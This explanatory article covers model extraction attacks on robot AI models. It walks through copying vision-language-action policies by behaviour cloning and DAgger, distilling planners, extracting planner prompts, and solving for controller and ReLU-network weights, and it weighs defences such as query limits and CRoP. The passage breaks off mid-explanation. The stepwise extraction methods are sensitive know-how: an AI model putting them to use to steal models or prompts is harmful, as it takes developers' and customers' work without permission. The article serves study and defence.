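# Model extraction attacks on robot AI: queries, side channels and file theft

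## A robot's AI model and the ways to take it

A robot's AI model is the trained neural network, or set of networks, that turns camera images and a user's request into movement. Training adjusts the network's weights (also called parameters), which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough. The architecture is the number, type and size of the layers that hold the weights, and how those layers connect. Model extraction means obtaining the weights or architecture of someone else's model, or copying its behaviour, without the owner's permission.

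Most research on extraction concerns models that companies rent out over the internet. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setting, in which a customer sends inputs to a prediction service, typically pays per query, and sees only the answers. A robot's answers are movements, which somebody has to record, and the computer that produces them may be in the customer's own building, where the customer can open it, measure it or read its disk.

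### From an order to a motor command

Suppose a robot with two arms packs orders in a warehouse. The order system sends it the text "one mug and one paperback, small box."

The robot's next steps are traditionally described as "sense, plan, act". *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) explains that perception turns raw sensor data into information such as obstacle positions, planning turns a map into waypoints, and control turns waypoints into motor commands. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in robots that use large pretrained models, divides the software into seven modules, all of which the packing robot needs. Perception converts the camera images into an observation, for example that a mug is upright and to the left of the box. The planning module breaks the order into steps. In many systems this module is a large language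 model or a vision-language model, which also takes images. The policy takes the current step and the latest observation and outputs an action, such as moving the left gripper three centimetres forward. Kinematics control works out which joint movements produce that action within the arm's physical limits, and the execution module drives the motors. The cameras then take the next image and the loop starts again. Middleware such as ROS 2 carries messages between the modules, and outside infrastructure supplies cloud services, remote monitoring and the software supply chain.

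The lowest layer often contains no neural network at all. A PID controller, one of the classic designs that Neupane and colleagues mention, compares where a joint is with where it should be and computes a correction:

correction = Kp × error + Ki × (error summed over time) + Kd × (rate of change of the error)

The three multipliers are the gains, and an engineer tunes them for each joint.

At the higher levels of a robot's control system, a single network now does much of the work that separate components used to do. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* dates the change to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model that also takes images as input and that Google had trained to output robot actions directly. Its predecessor, RT-1, had 35 million parameters, while the RT-2 models had billions. Google called RT-2 a vision-language-action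 model (VLA), and the term is still used. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a VLA combines perception, planning and control, which used to be separate layers.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) gives the definition in symbols. At each call the input is (I₁, …, Iₙ, l, q): one image from each of n cameras, the written instruction l, and the robot's joint state q. The output is a single action or an action chunk (a₁, …, aₕ) containing the next h actions. For a robot with 14 joints and chunks of 50 actions (sizes chosen for illustration), one call returns 700 numbers, whereas an image classifier may return a single label.

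A VLA seldom works alone, though. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model family with a separate planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which splits a job of several minutes into steps, coordinates with the VLA to carry them out and tracks progress. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), also recommends low-level controllers underneath the model for collision-free motion, balance and force. So the system worth stealing usually consists of several models and some ordinary code, and a thief may want only one part.

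### On board, in the cloud, or both

How an attacker can take a robot's AI model depends largely on the model's size. Many robot models are too large to run fully on the robot and rely on cloud servers instead, according to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026). Parada announced Google's newest VLA on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). It runs on cloud servers, which delays commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

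The start-up Physical Intelligence sells access in the same form. According to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload data, fine-tune a model (train it further on their own task) on the company's computers and then query the result through a hosted gateway. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* that the company has acknowledged connection problems in some early uses.

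Action chunks let the robot keep moving while it waits for the server. If a chunk covers one second of movement and the server takes 0.3 seconds to answer, the robot can request the next chunk while carrying out the current one.

Google released Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 on 30 July 2026. The model runs on the robot and is designed for sites where the network is slow or missing. The 2025 version took 250 milliseconds to go from perception to action, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*.

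The packing robot could combine the two arrangements. Its planner decides every few seconds and can tolerate a slow link, so it could be ER 2, which developers reach through Google AI Studio. An on-board VLA would move the arms. The joint controllers would stay on the robot in any case, because a moving joint needs corrections faster than a server could send them.

Where the VLA runs affects which attacks a thief can try. If it runs on a server, the robot has no VLA weights on its disk, and its processor emits no signal that depends on them. The thief can still record the model's answers or break into the company that runs the server. If the VLA runs on the robot, anyone who has the robot can try queries, side channels and file theft.

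### What the owner may want to keep secret

The weights are the expensive part of the model because they hold the result of all the training. The architecture is less valuable, but a rival who learns it knows what to build and can carry out several attacks on the weights more easily.

The planner may be a public model with a private prompt. For the packing robot, the prompt might include house rules (no books on top of glasses) and a list of the skills the planner can call: pick, place, scan label, ask for help. It may run to a few pages, and its wording has to be worked out by trial and error. Controller gains are a handful of numbers per joint. A competent engineer could tune them again, so they seem hardly worth stealing on their own.

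Customer-specific fine-tuning is easy to overlook, but it may matter most for a working robot. Google DeepMind tested On-Device 2 on robots that it introduced only in the last phase of training, and plotted success against the hours of data per task. As the hours grew, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot and from 6.7% to 53.3% on a robot named SO101. These are the developer's own measurements, but the gains are large. A base model that mostly failed on both robots became useful on one of them after training on data from that robot. If the warehouse company recorded that data, the resulting weights contain its work as well as the developer's.

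An attacker may target the training data instead of the model, either to learn whether a particular recording was in the training set (membership inference) or to reconstruct training images from the model (model inversion). Zhao and colleagues list training data reconstruction among the goals of extraction attackers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) more usefully separates extraction, which yields the model, from model inversion, which is one of the things an attacker can then do with it. A competitor wants a robot that packs rather than the warehouse's camera footage, although the warehouse's customers would mind if that footage were exposed.

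### Three routes

The victim model is the model under attack, and the surrogate is the model the attacker ends up using in its place. A query is one input given to the victim model, with the answer recorded.

| Route | Access needed | What it yields | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the answers | Sending inputs to the model, or at least logging its inputs and actions | A surrogate that behaves like the victim; for simple models, the parameters themselves | Query fees or robot time, plus the training of the surrogate |
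| Measure the hardware while it computes | A probe near the running computer, or a program on the same machine | The architecture; in some experiments, weights | Instruments, skill and many repeated measurements |
| Break in and copy the files | Read access to the robot's storage or memory, or to the developer's servers | Whatever the files contain: weights, architecture, often planner text and gains | The break-in; little computation afterwards, unless the owner encrypted the files |

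Zhao and colleagues sort the published attacks somewhat differently, into five families. Query-based attacks study the model's outputs for chosen inputs. Data-driven attacks use whatever data the attacker has or can synthesise. Side-channel attacks exploit physical or system effects of computation, such as timing, power use or electromagnetic emission. Gradient-based attacks need a model that reveals gradients, which measure how its output or error shifts with small changes to inputs or weights. The fifth family covers attacks specific to text, images or graphs. Apart from the side-channel attacks, nearly all of these belong in the table's top row. No family is devoted to copying files, which is reasonable for a survey of rented services but is an omission when the victim model is shipped to the customer inside a machine.

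The top row covers very different kinds of attack. In one, the attacker trains a surrogate on recorded pairs of inputs and outputs. In another, the attacker treats each answer as an equation and solves for the parameters. Zhao and colleagues report that an exact solution takes one to four queries per parameter for linear models such as logistic regression. They warn that the equations become increasingly hard to set up and solve for deep networks, and a VLA is a very deep network. Other attackers train a separate model to guess the victim's architecture from its responses.

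*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* groups attacks that imitate a model's behaviour by the data available to the attacker. Some attackers have the training data or similar data, while others generate inputs from scratch and refine them using the victim model's outputs as feedback. The second method seems harder to use on a robot, because each invented query would need several camera views, an instruction and joint readings that are all consistent with one another.

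Attacks also differ in how much the attacker sees, whichever route they take. Gong and colleagues use four levels of access: none, black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of attacks that mislead VLAs, describes two of them for robots. With black-box access, the attacker submits observations and instructions and sees only the predicted actions. White-box access also gives the attacker the policy's gradients. An attacker with grey-box access, which lies between these two, has partial knowledge of the model's structure or parameters.

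Someone who films the packing robot from the aisle has less than black-box access. The film shows how the arms moved after the controllers smoothed or limited the commands, and it lacks the joint readings and wrist-camera images that the policy received. The robot's operator can get much better data by logging the middleware's messages. A customer of a hosted model already has the model's inputs and outputs, since the customer's own robot sends the observations and receives the actions.

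### What counts as a successful copy

The lowest grade of success is a copy that performs the task as well as the victim, for example by packing as many orders. The next is high fidelity, which means that the copy's outputs match the victim's often or closely, even when the victim is wrong. The highest is obtaining the exact weights, which reproduce the victim's computation in full when combined with the architecture and the surrounding code (image resizing, action scaling).

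Equal performance does not imply fidelity. Suppose that both models attempt the same five items:

| Item | Victim's grasp and result | Copy's grasp and result |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | handle, packed | rim, packed |
| Paperback | spine, packed | spine, packed |
| Bottle | neck, dropped | body, packed |
| Carton | top, packed | side, dropped |
| Soft toy | middle, packed | middle, packed |

The victim model and the copy each pack four items out of five, a success rate of 80%, but they choose the same grasp for only two, so fidelity is 40%. They also fail on different items. The victim drops the bottle, which the copy handles without trouble. The copy is therefore good enough for a competitor who wants a packing robot, but not for an attacker who wants to find the victim's weaknesses by practising on the copy.

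Real policies output coordinates rather than named grasps, which makes fidelity harder to define. If the victim aims at a mug's handle 5 cm to the right of centre and the copy aims at the rim 4 cm to the left, their targets are 9 cm apart. Whether a 9 mm gap would also count as disagreement depends on the chosen tolerance. Some policies also draw their actions partly at random, so even the victim would not exactly reproduce its own actions on a second run. Liu and colleagues note that a small error at one step can change the next observation and grow over a long task. A copy that closely matches the victim on single recorded images may therefore still diverge from it over a whole order.

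### Which models need stealing

By November 2026, some large robot models are free to download, so nobody has to steal them. Physical Intelligence has published π0 and π0.5. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) announced the release on 11 November of Praxis-1, a robot model with 27 billion parameters that predicts video along with actions, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Runway reports a success rate of 46.2% over 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, an Nvidia benchmark, and claims that no VLA with open weights does better. The model still failed in more than half of the attempts, which leaves plenty of room for private improvement.

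The strongest models from several developers remain closed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is available only to partners such as Apptronik and Boston Dynamics. Physical Intelligence and its competitor Generalist both opened waiting lists for hosted access on 13 October 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*. Customers of a hosted model generally get its answers but never see its weights. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has so far talked only about selling its software together with its hardware.

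Google keeps Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 private and, according to the July 2026 model card, distributes it only to "Trusted Testers". But because the model runs on the robot, it has to be there in some form, outside Google's premises. Vetting the testers reduces the number of people who could try to copy the model, but doesn't limit what a dishonest tester, or someone who breaks into a tester's robot, could do with the machine.

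Private derivatives of open models are another group of targets, and probably an easier one. Ultra, whose robots pack warehouse orders, is listed as a partner of both Physical Intelligence and Runway, so a company in its position can rent a hosted model or adapt a downloaded one. If such a company fine-tunes Praxis-1 in private, anyone who identifies the base model starts with grey-box access, because the architecture and original weights are public and only the changes made by fine-tuning are secret.

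Those changes may not always be worth stealing. Parada reports that On-Device 2 adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. A competitor that already has a good base model could record that many demonstrations itself. Theft is more worthwhile when the fine-tuning took months of correcting the robot's failures in a real warehouse, or when the base model is closed.

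## Copying a robot's policy from its answers

Robot developers often train a policy by imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and a network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. The simplest form of this technique is behaviour cloning. Anyone who can record a finished policy at work can copy it the same way, using the victim model in place of the human demonstrator. The methods are public, so a thief's main difficulty is getting the right recordings.

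### The attack step by step

Suppose a thief rents the packing robot's VLA from a hosted service, uses it to control a robot in a workshop, and downloads an open model to turn into the copy. Researchers usually call the copy, or surrogate, the "student" while it is still being trained.

The thief first chooses observations. The simplest way is to let the robot pack ordinary orders and keep every camera image, instruction and joint reading. A more careful thief also puts odd items on the table, moves the box or dims the lights, because the student will otherwise have no examples of those situations. For each observation oᵢ, the thief then records the victim's action aᵢ.

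Next comes training. If the policy picks from a short list of actions, the usual behaviour-cloning loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Here θ stands for the student's weights, N is the number of recorded pairs, and π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the student gives to the action the victim took. The loss falls to zero when the student gives probability 1 to every recorded action. Robot actions are more often continuous numbers, such as centimetres of gripper movement. A common loss is then the mean squared difference:

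L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ‖aᵢ − π_θ(oᵢ)‖²

If the victim moved the gripper 3 cm and the student outputs 2.5 cm, that pair adds 0.25 to the sum.

After training the student, the thief lets it control the robot on new orders and notes where it drops things or does something the victim would not have done. The thief uses those situations for the next batch of queries, and repeats the cycle until the copy is good enough or the thief runs out of money.

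### Why small errors grow

A thief could skip the last step and just train on a large log of the victim's work, but that log contains only situations the victim reached. Once the student controls the robot, it reaches others. If it puts the gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the next image may resemble nothing in the log, and the student has no example of how to recover. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong as well.

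Let T be the number of decisions in a task and ε the student's average error rate per decision, measured on the states that the victim visits. Under the standard bound for plain behaviour cloning, the student makes on average at most εT² more wrong decisions per run than the victim. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is at most 0.001 × 100² = 10 more wrong decisions per run, or a tenth of all decisions in the task.

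An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 decisions adds up to 0.1. In the worst case, all of that falls on the first decision, so one run in ten goes wrong at once and never recovers. Each of those runs contains 100 wrong decisions, so the average across all runs is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the run instead, the first one comes halfway through on average, and the expected number of wrong decisions is about 5.

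The bound grows much more slowly if the thief can query the victim on the states that the student reaches. DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, does this in rounds. In each round, the student runs, the expert (here the victim) labels each state with the action it would have taken, and the student retrains on all the data so far. The extra penalty is then at most about u × εT, where u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

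Suppose the victim always needs two more decisions to correct a mistake. Counting those as lost too gives u = 3, and the bound becomes 3 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.3 wrong decisions per run instead of 10. But if the mistake has knocked a mug off the table, no expert can undo it, and u can be as large as T, which makes the bound εT² again. So extra queries help most in tasks where mistakes can be corrected. The comparison also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because its ε is the error rate on the student's own states, and reducing that to 0.001 takes several rounds of queries and training.

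This method works well against a hosted model. The student controls the thief's robot, while the thief sends each observation to the victim model and adds its answer to the training data without executing it on the arm. A thief who has only a log of past work can't use this method, because it requires the victim's answers to new observations.

### Experiments on simulated controllers

The first experiments in policy stealing used far smaller models than a VLA. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) describes copying policies for CartPole, a simulation in which the policy receives four numbers and moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Behzadan and Hsu trained the victim policies with three reinforcement-learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO2), which improve a policy by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. They then recorded 1,000,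 2,500 or 5,000 observations of each victim.

Behzadan and Hsu trained their student networks with Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, in which a network learns to estimate the value of each action. The network first trains on the recordings, with a penalty unless it scores the victim's action above the alternatives by a set margin. It then continues training in the environment, so the attacker needs a simulator and the victim's reward signal as well as the recordings. Behzadan and Hsu stopped after 100,000 training steps, which they considered too few for an optimal policy.

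They measured the student's resemblance to the victim indirectly, by making small changes to an observation until the student's action changed and then checking whether the same changes also altered the victim's action. They did not report how often the two chose the same action. The table gives the average number of successes per 500-step episode.

| Victim's training algorithm | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
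|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.30 | 78.19 | 175.11 |
| A2C | 21.58 | 151.47 | 156.44 |
| PPO2 | 74.71 | 112.96 | 173.94 |

Students trained on more recordings shared more of the victim's weaknesses, but the gain was uneven. For A2C, almost all of it came between 1,000 and 2,500 observations. In another test, Behzadan and Hsu used each student to train an attacker that chose when to disturb the victim's observations. Even with students trained on only 1,000 observations, 6 to 11 disturbances per episode reduced the victims' reward by 478 to 491 points, so a rough copy was enough for sabotage, at least in this very simple game.

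Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, assumed that the attacker does not know which algorithm trained the victim policy, so their attack begins by guessing it. They trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms, recorded 50 action sequences from each policy, and used the 12,500 sequences to train a classifier. In CartPole, the classifier identified the correct algorithm 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for a random guess. The rate varied from 54% for ACER to 99% for PPO. The attacker trains the classifier using only their own policies, and then needs a recording of 200 actions from the victim to make the guess.

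The second stage is generative adversarial imitation learning. A discriminator network learns to tell the student's behaviour from the victim's, while the student learns to make the two indistinguishable. The student matched the victim's reward in the second training cycle when both used PPO, but never matched it when the victim used ACER and the student used PPO. Chen and colleagues estimate that this stage takes about as much effort as training a new policy from scratch, which weakens the economic case for stealing a small policy.

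They also measured fidelity by giving both models the same states, sampling 100 actions from each, and comparing the two distributions by their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For PPO, the divergence was below 0.05 on 97% of states. A policy trained independently with the same algorithm differed much more from the victim, so the attack had copied behavior particular to that victim.

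Chen and colleagues describe this result as 97% fidelity, but that doesn't mean the copy took the same action as the victim 97% of the time. For example, a copy that pushes left 70% of the time would pass the test against a victim that pushes left half the time, because their divergence under the paper's formula, with natural logarithms, is 0.042.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the networks that Chen and colleagues used had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which for CartPole means fewer than 5,000 weights, while some VLAs have billions. Chen and colleagues tested the complete copying procedure only in CartPole. They used the video game Pong for the algorithm classifier and for a test of misleading inputs. They expected the attack to work for robot navigation and motion control, but did not test this.

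Both attacks need the victim's environment, or a good simulation of it. *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025), a dissertation from an industrial doctoral programme at Bosch, presents Stealthy Imitation, an attack on control policies that works without access to the environment in which the owner uses the policy. Most combinations of sensor readings that an attacker without this access could invent never occur in practice, and the student learns little from the victim's answers to them. Zhuang's method includes a probabilistic model of the states the victim encounters and uses a reward to guide the attack.

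Searching for realistic inputs this way is at least conceivable for a controller that reads a dozen numbers. Another attack in the same dissertation uses pretrained image generators to produce queries and gradually steers them towards the victim's training data. An attacker could try to produce camera views for a VLA with this method, but it would be hard to make the views consistent with one another.

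### What changes on a physical robot

A physical arm yields data more slowly than a simulated CartPole, which runs as fast as the computer allows. At two calls a second, a robot yields 7,200 pairs of observations and actions per hour. The 5,000 observations in the largest CartPole test would take 42 minutes, and a million would take about 139 hours, or nearly six days without a break. If somebody has to spend 20 seconds resetting the table after every 50 seconds of work, the million takes about 194 hours. A thief with ten robots could collect them in a tenth of the time.

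A million pairs may also contain less information than a million independent pairs would. Two images taken half a second apart are nearly the same, so consecutive pairs partly repeat each other. Each recorded action chunk contains many actions, but the victim produced all of them from one observation.

Whether six days is long depends on what the thief wants to copy. Suppose that an open model could learn one packing task from 200 examples, which is more than Google's on-board model typically needs for a new robot, and that each example contains 100 decisions. The thief would need 20,000 pairs, or less than three hours of recording, to copy how the victim packs certain items at a certain table. The victim's ability to handle unfamiliar objects, rooms and instructions is much more valuable, but nobody could collect examples of all those in a few hours. Ordinary imitation learning therefore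 seems well able to copy a narrow skill, while copying a general model might cost more than it saves.

Continuous outputs cause another difficulty, because the average of two good actions can be a bad one. Suppose the victim robot passes a bottle on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the other half. A student trained to minimise squared error will steer down the middle and hit the bottle. The thief can avoid this by using a student that represents a distribution of actions instead of a single average. Several modern robot policies already work this way, so the difficulty is not much of an obstacle.

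If the victim's policy is partly random, a thief can learn little from one recorded action about how likely the alternatives were. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 actions per state to compare their models. At two calls a second, that would take 50 seconds per state, and nobody can return a physical scene to exactly the same state 100 times. With a hosted model, though, the thief can send the same stored images repeatedly without moving the robot.

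Some states are hard to reach. For example, someone has to tear a carton or jam a gripper to record how the victim handles it. The thief may have to accept a copy that packs well in normal conditions but fails unpredictably when something goes wrong.

### Copying by watching

A competitor may have no access to the model and only be able to watch the robot in a showroom or a customer's video. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) includes deployed robots among the systems whose policies an outside observer could clone without the owner's consent.

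Experiments described as passive copying give the attacker much more than a video. Behzadan and Hsu call their observation passive because the attacker does not interfere during recording, but their attacker reads the exact state, action and reward at every step. An attacker with only a video has to estimate both states and commands from the images, and each estimate adds error before training begins.

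The watcher also can't choose the observations or get the victim's answer for a state that the student reached, so the εT² bound applies. If the video shows the robot packing only mugs, the student learns only about packing mugs. An engineer could still learn useful things from video without training a model, such as the order in which the robot packs a mixed box or where it grips a soft bag.

### Copying the planner

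A language-based planner is easier to copy than the policy beneath it, because its answers are text. A thief with access to the packing robot's planner can submit many invented orders at once, without a robot. If each answer takes five seconds and the service accepts 100 requests in parallel, a million answers take about 14 hours.

The thief then trains a smaller or cheaper language model on the recorded orders and plans, a process called distillation. RAND's *Model Extraction*, an entry in a security guide from the US research organisation, describes the same attack on language models in general. If the request rate isn't limited, an attacker can collect thousands of question-and-answer pairs and train an imitation at a fraction of the original cost. An imitation of the packing planner would be of limited use by itself, because its plans rely on skills such as "pick" and "scan label" that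 the thief's robot must also have.

If the planner is a public model with a private prompt, a thief may not need to train anything to copy it. A user who can type or speak to the planner may get it to repeat or paraphrase the prompt. Zhuang counts prompt extraction as model stealing because the prompt determines what the model does. His defence, ProxyPrompt, replaces the original prompt with an optimised substitute that keeps the model useful but doesn't reveal the original's meaning if extracted. His examples include ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks that are fairly close to a robot planner's.

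A thief can still learn how the robot behaves when the wording of its prompt is hidden. If the packing robot never puts a book on top of a glass, a thief can discover the rule by ordering books and glasses together a few times. The owner also presumably has to optimise a new substitute prompt whenever the warehouse changes its rules.

### How strong the evidence is for robots

Security researchers have studied attacks on robot models intensively in the last few years, but they have paid little attention to copying. Gong and colleagues' June 2026 survey coded 96 papers, and its tables for the foundation model, the robot itself and the supporting infrastructure list no model extraction attacks. The closest entries concern privacy. One group inferred whether particular robot trajectories were in a VLA's training data. Another showed that anyone who can run a robot policy fine-tuned for one user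 can infer that user's preferences from its behaviour. Both attacks get information from a model's outputs, but neither copies the model.

The survey by Gong and colleagues is weaker evidence of a gap than it might seem, because they could have missed a good paper on stealing VLAs. The search terms they list include "backdoor", "poisoning" and "membership inference", but not extraction or stealing, and they describe their collection as representative, not exhaustive.

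Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks up to 15 August 2026, but their classification fits copying poorly. They define an attack surface as the first boundary where an adversary can make some representation in the system untrustworthy, and a thief who records a robot's answers leaves every representation in it intact. Their scheme includes confidentiality as a possible aim of an attack, so it doesn't rule extraction out, but a researcher who looked for corrupted inputs, plans and commands could easily miss it.

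People who teach robot security have known about the threat for some time. Mittal and Chen (2023), in *AI Security Threats against Pervasive Robotic Systems*, outline a university course that covers how an attacker can copy a robot's model by exploiting its inference engine. But the case studies they name for the lab on such attacks are a malware detector and the language model GPT-2, neither of which is a robot. Watermarking researchers have come closer to copying a robot's policy by distilling marked VLAs, but they did so to test whether the mark survives.

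RAND's guide rates the difficulty of model extraction as low to moderate and the consequences as high. It says control policies are harder to extract because their outputs are complex, but that imitation learning still makes it feasible. The rating assumes the victim has no safeguards such as access controls or query limits. It seems about right for a language-based planner behind an open interface. For a policy that performs one task in one place, "moderate" is plausible, since the thief would do much the same work as a developer fine-tuning a model. For a general vision-language-action (VLA) model on a physical robot, the rating is an extrapolation from other systems. Neither results on CartPole, a simple simulated control task, nor a lack of published attacks on such models can settle whether it holds. A convincing test would copy a strong closed VLA from a stated number of hours of robot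 recordings, then report the copy's success rate and its fidelity to the original on tasks outside those recordings.

### Defences and what they cost the user

Limits on the number of queries are the simplest defence, and they work better for planners than for policies. A robot that makes two calls a second makes 172,800 in a day of continuous work. The provider must allow that many to keep a customer's robot running, which lets a thief collect a million query-answer pairs in less than six days of apparently normal operation. The limit does prevent a thief from collecting them in an hour with a thousand parallel connections. If the model runs on board, the owner may have no server on which to count the queries.

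The provider can also look for suspicious queries. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence because imitation learning may produce recognisable patterns, but they doubt that existing detectors would catch their attack, since it uses only normal states. A thief who only logs a working robot sends the same queries as an honest customer.

DAgger may be easier to detect. When a robot carries out the victim model's action, the next camera image should show the result. In DAgger, the student model moves the robot while the thief only records the victim's answers, so the images stop matching those answers. A provider could check for this mismatch, but honest customers would cause some false alarms, for example when a safety controller overrides a movement or an engineer compares two policies side by side. If a false alarm cut off the service, the robot would stop mid-task. The provider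 would also have to keep and analyse the customer's camera images, and a warehouse may object to that.

A traditional defence for image classifiers is to return only the label and withhold the probabilities. A robot policy normally returns only an action, and Chen and colleagues needed nothing more. The owner could make the actions less precise, for instance by rounding them to the nearest centimetre. This would introduce errors of up to 5 mm at every step for an honest user's robot, but a student model trained on thousands of slightly different examples could average out much of the error. For a planner, the owner can return the next skill to call and withhold the explanation. This gives a thief less to train on, but it also makes it harder for the operator to find out why the robot made a mistake, such as putting a bottle in the wrong box.

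The most developed defence for policies adds randomness to their actions. Behzadan and Hsu proposed the idea in 2019, and Piazza and Behzadan developed it in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (2021). Their method uses Q-values, the policy's estimates of the total future reward from taking each action in the current state. With probability δ, the policy takes its best action. Otherwise, it chooses at random among the alternatives whose Q-value is less than ρ below the best one, or takes the best action if there are none.

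The owner can calculate a bound on the expected loss of reward. A single decision loses at most (1 − δ)ρ on average, and N decisions lose at most N(1 − δ)ρ. With δ = 0.7, ρ = 0.01 and 100 decisions, the bound is 100 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.3 units of reward, in a task where each decision can earn up to 1. However, the calculation relies on the policy's own estimates, and Piazza and Behzadan stress that CRoP limits the expected loss and not the true loss of performance.

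They tested CRoP on CartPole and the video games Breakout and Space Invaders, using the same type of student as Behzadan and Hsu. In one Space Invaders setting with δ = 0.7, CRoP replaced 7,117 of 23,730 actions, or 30%. Students trained on the randomised recordings generally performed worse than students trained on clean ones, but mainly early in training, so CRoP seems to delay copying more than it prevents it.

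Piazza and Behzadan's own analysis suggests that the delay can be short. If an attacker can return to a state and sample again until the best action appears, each useful pair takes 1/δ attempts on average. With δ = 0.7, a million useful pairs take about 1.43 million queries, and the robot's time rises from 139 hours to 198. The analysis assumes that the attacker can recognise the best action. When δ is above one half, the attacker can usually do so by resending a stored observation several times, because the best action is also the most frequent one.

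CRoP is also awkward to apply to a VLA. It needs a list of possible actions and a Q-value for each, but a VLA trained by imitation usually outputs continuous movements with no estimate of their value, so the owner would have to train a separate network to supply the estimates. A random alternative action might lose one point in Space Invaders, but on a robot it could weaken the grip on a glass or swing the arm unexpectedly beside a worker.

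Zhan and colleagues randomise at the level of whole policies. They train an ensemble of policies that all perform nearly optimally, while a simulated observer tries to learn from their combined demonstrations. Training improves the policies while making the observer's copy worse. In the bottle example, one policy could always pass on the left and another always on the right, and a naive student would steer into the bottle. Each movement remains sensible, which is an advantage over CRoP. But the owner has to train and maintain several good policies, and people who work beside the robot have to get used to it doing the same job differently from one run to the next. A thief who sorts the recordings by style before training, or uses a student that can represent both routes, may still get a working copy.

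## Computing exact parameters from answers

For some models, an attacker can treat the victim model's answers as equations and solve for its weights instead of training a student model. The resulting copy can be far more accurate than a trained imitation.

### Linear controllers

The easiest model to solve is a linear controller. It multiplies the robot's state x, a list of n numbers such as positions and speeds, by a fixed table of gains K to get the motor command u:

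u = Kx

Suppose a joint controller reads a position error x₁ and a speed x₂ and outputs u = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂. The thief logs two moments:

- The state (2, 1) produces the command 7.5, so 2k₁ + k₂ = 7.5.
- The state (1, 3) produces the command 2.5, so k₁ + 3k₂ = 2.5.

The only solution is k₁ = 4 and k₂ = −0.5. If the second state had been (4, 2), the command would have been 15. The second equation would then be the first one doubled, leaving infinitely many solutions. The states therefore have to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With n such states, the thief can determine K exactly. For a controller with several motors, n states are also enough, because each state produces one command, and so one equation, per motor.

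Some controllers add a constant offset, so that u = Kx + b. One more query gives the offset. The simplest choice is the state (0, 0), where the command equals b. The PID formula in the packing robot's joint controllers is linear in its three error terms, so three suitable log entries give all three gains. In practice, a thief would log a few hundred entries and find the gains that fit them best, which averages out measurement noise.

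Tramèr and colleagues used equation solving to attack commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Logistic regression, for example, returns a probability p that satisfies log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, so each answer again gives one linear equation in w and b.

### Bends in a ReLU network

A neural network is nonlinear because each hidden neuron applies an activation function to its weighted sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This makes the network linear in pieces. Its output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, where the line bends. An input at which a neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero is called a critical point.

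Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

f(x) = 2 × max(0, 3x − 1.5)

The thief knows none of the three numbers. Queries at 0 and 0.25 both return 0, while queries at 1 and 2 return 3 and 9. The slope on the right is therefore 6, and the line through the last two points reaches zero at x = 0.5, the critical point.

But the thief can't tell whether the formula is 2 × max(0, 3x − 1.5), 6 × max(0, x − 0.5) or 1 × max(0, 6x − 3), because all three give the same answer for every x. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weight by c cancels the change. The thief doesn't need to know which version is the original, because a robot would move the same way with any of them. Reordering the neurons in a layer makes no difference either. For this reason, *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU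 Neural Networks* (2025) defines the attacker's goal as an equivalent network, not identical weights.

When the network has more than one input, the thief compares slopes in several directions. If f(x₁, x₂) = 2 × max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), crossing the bend changes the slope by 6 along x₁ and by 2 along x₂. This 3-to-1 ratio gives the neuron's incoming weights up to scale, which researchers call its signature. At the critical point (0.5, 0), 3 × 0.5 + 0 + b must equal zero, so the offset b is −1.5.

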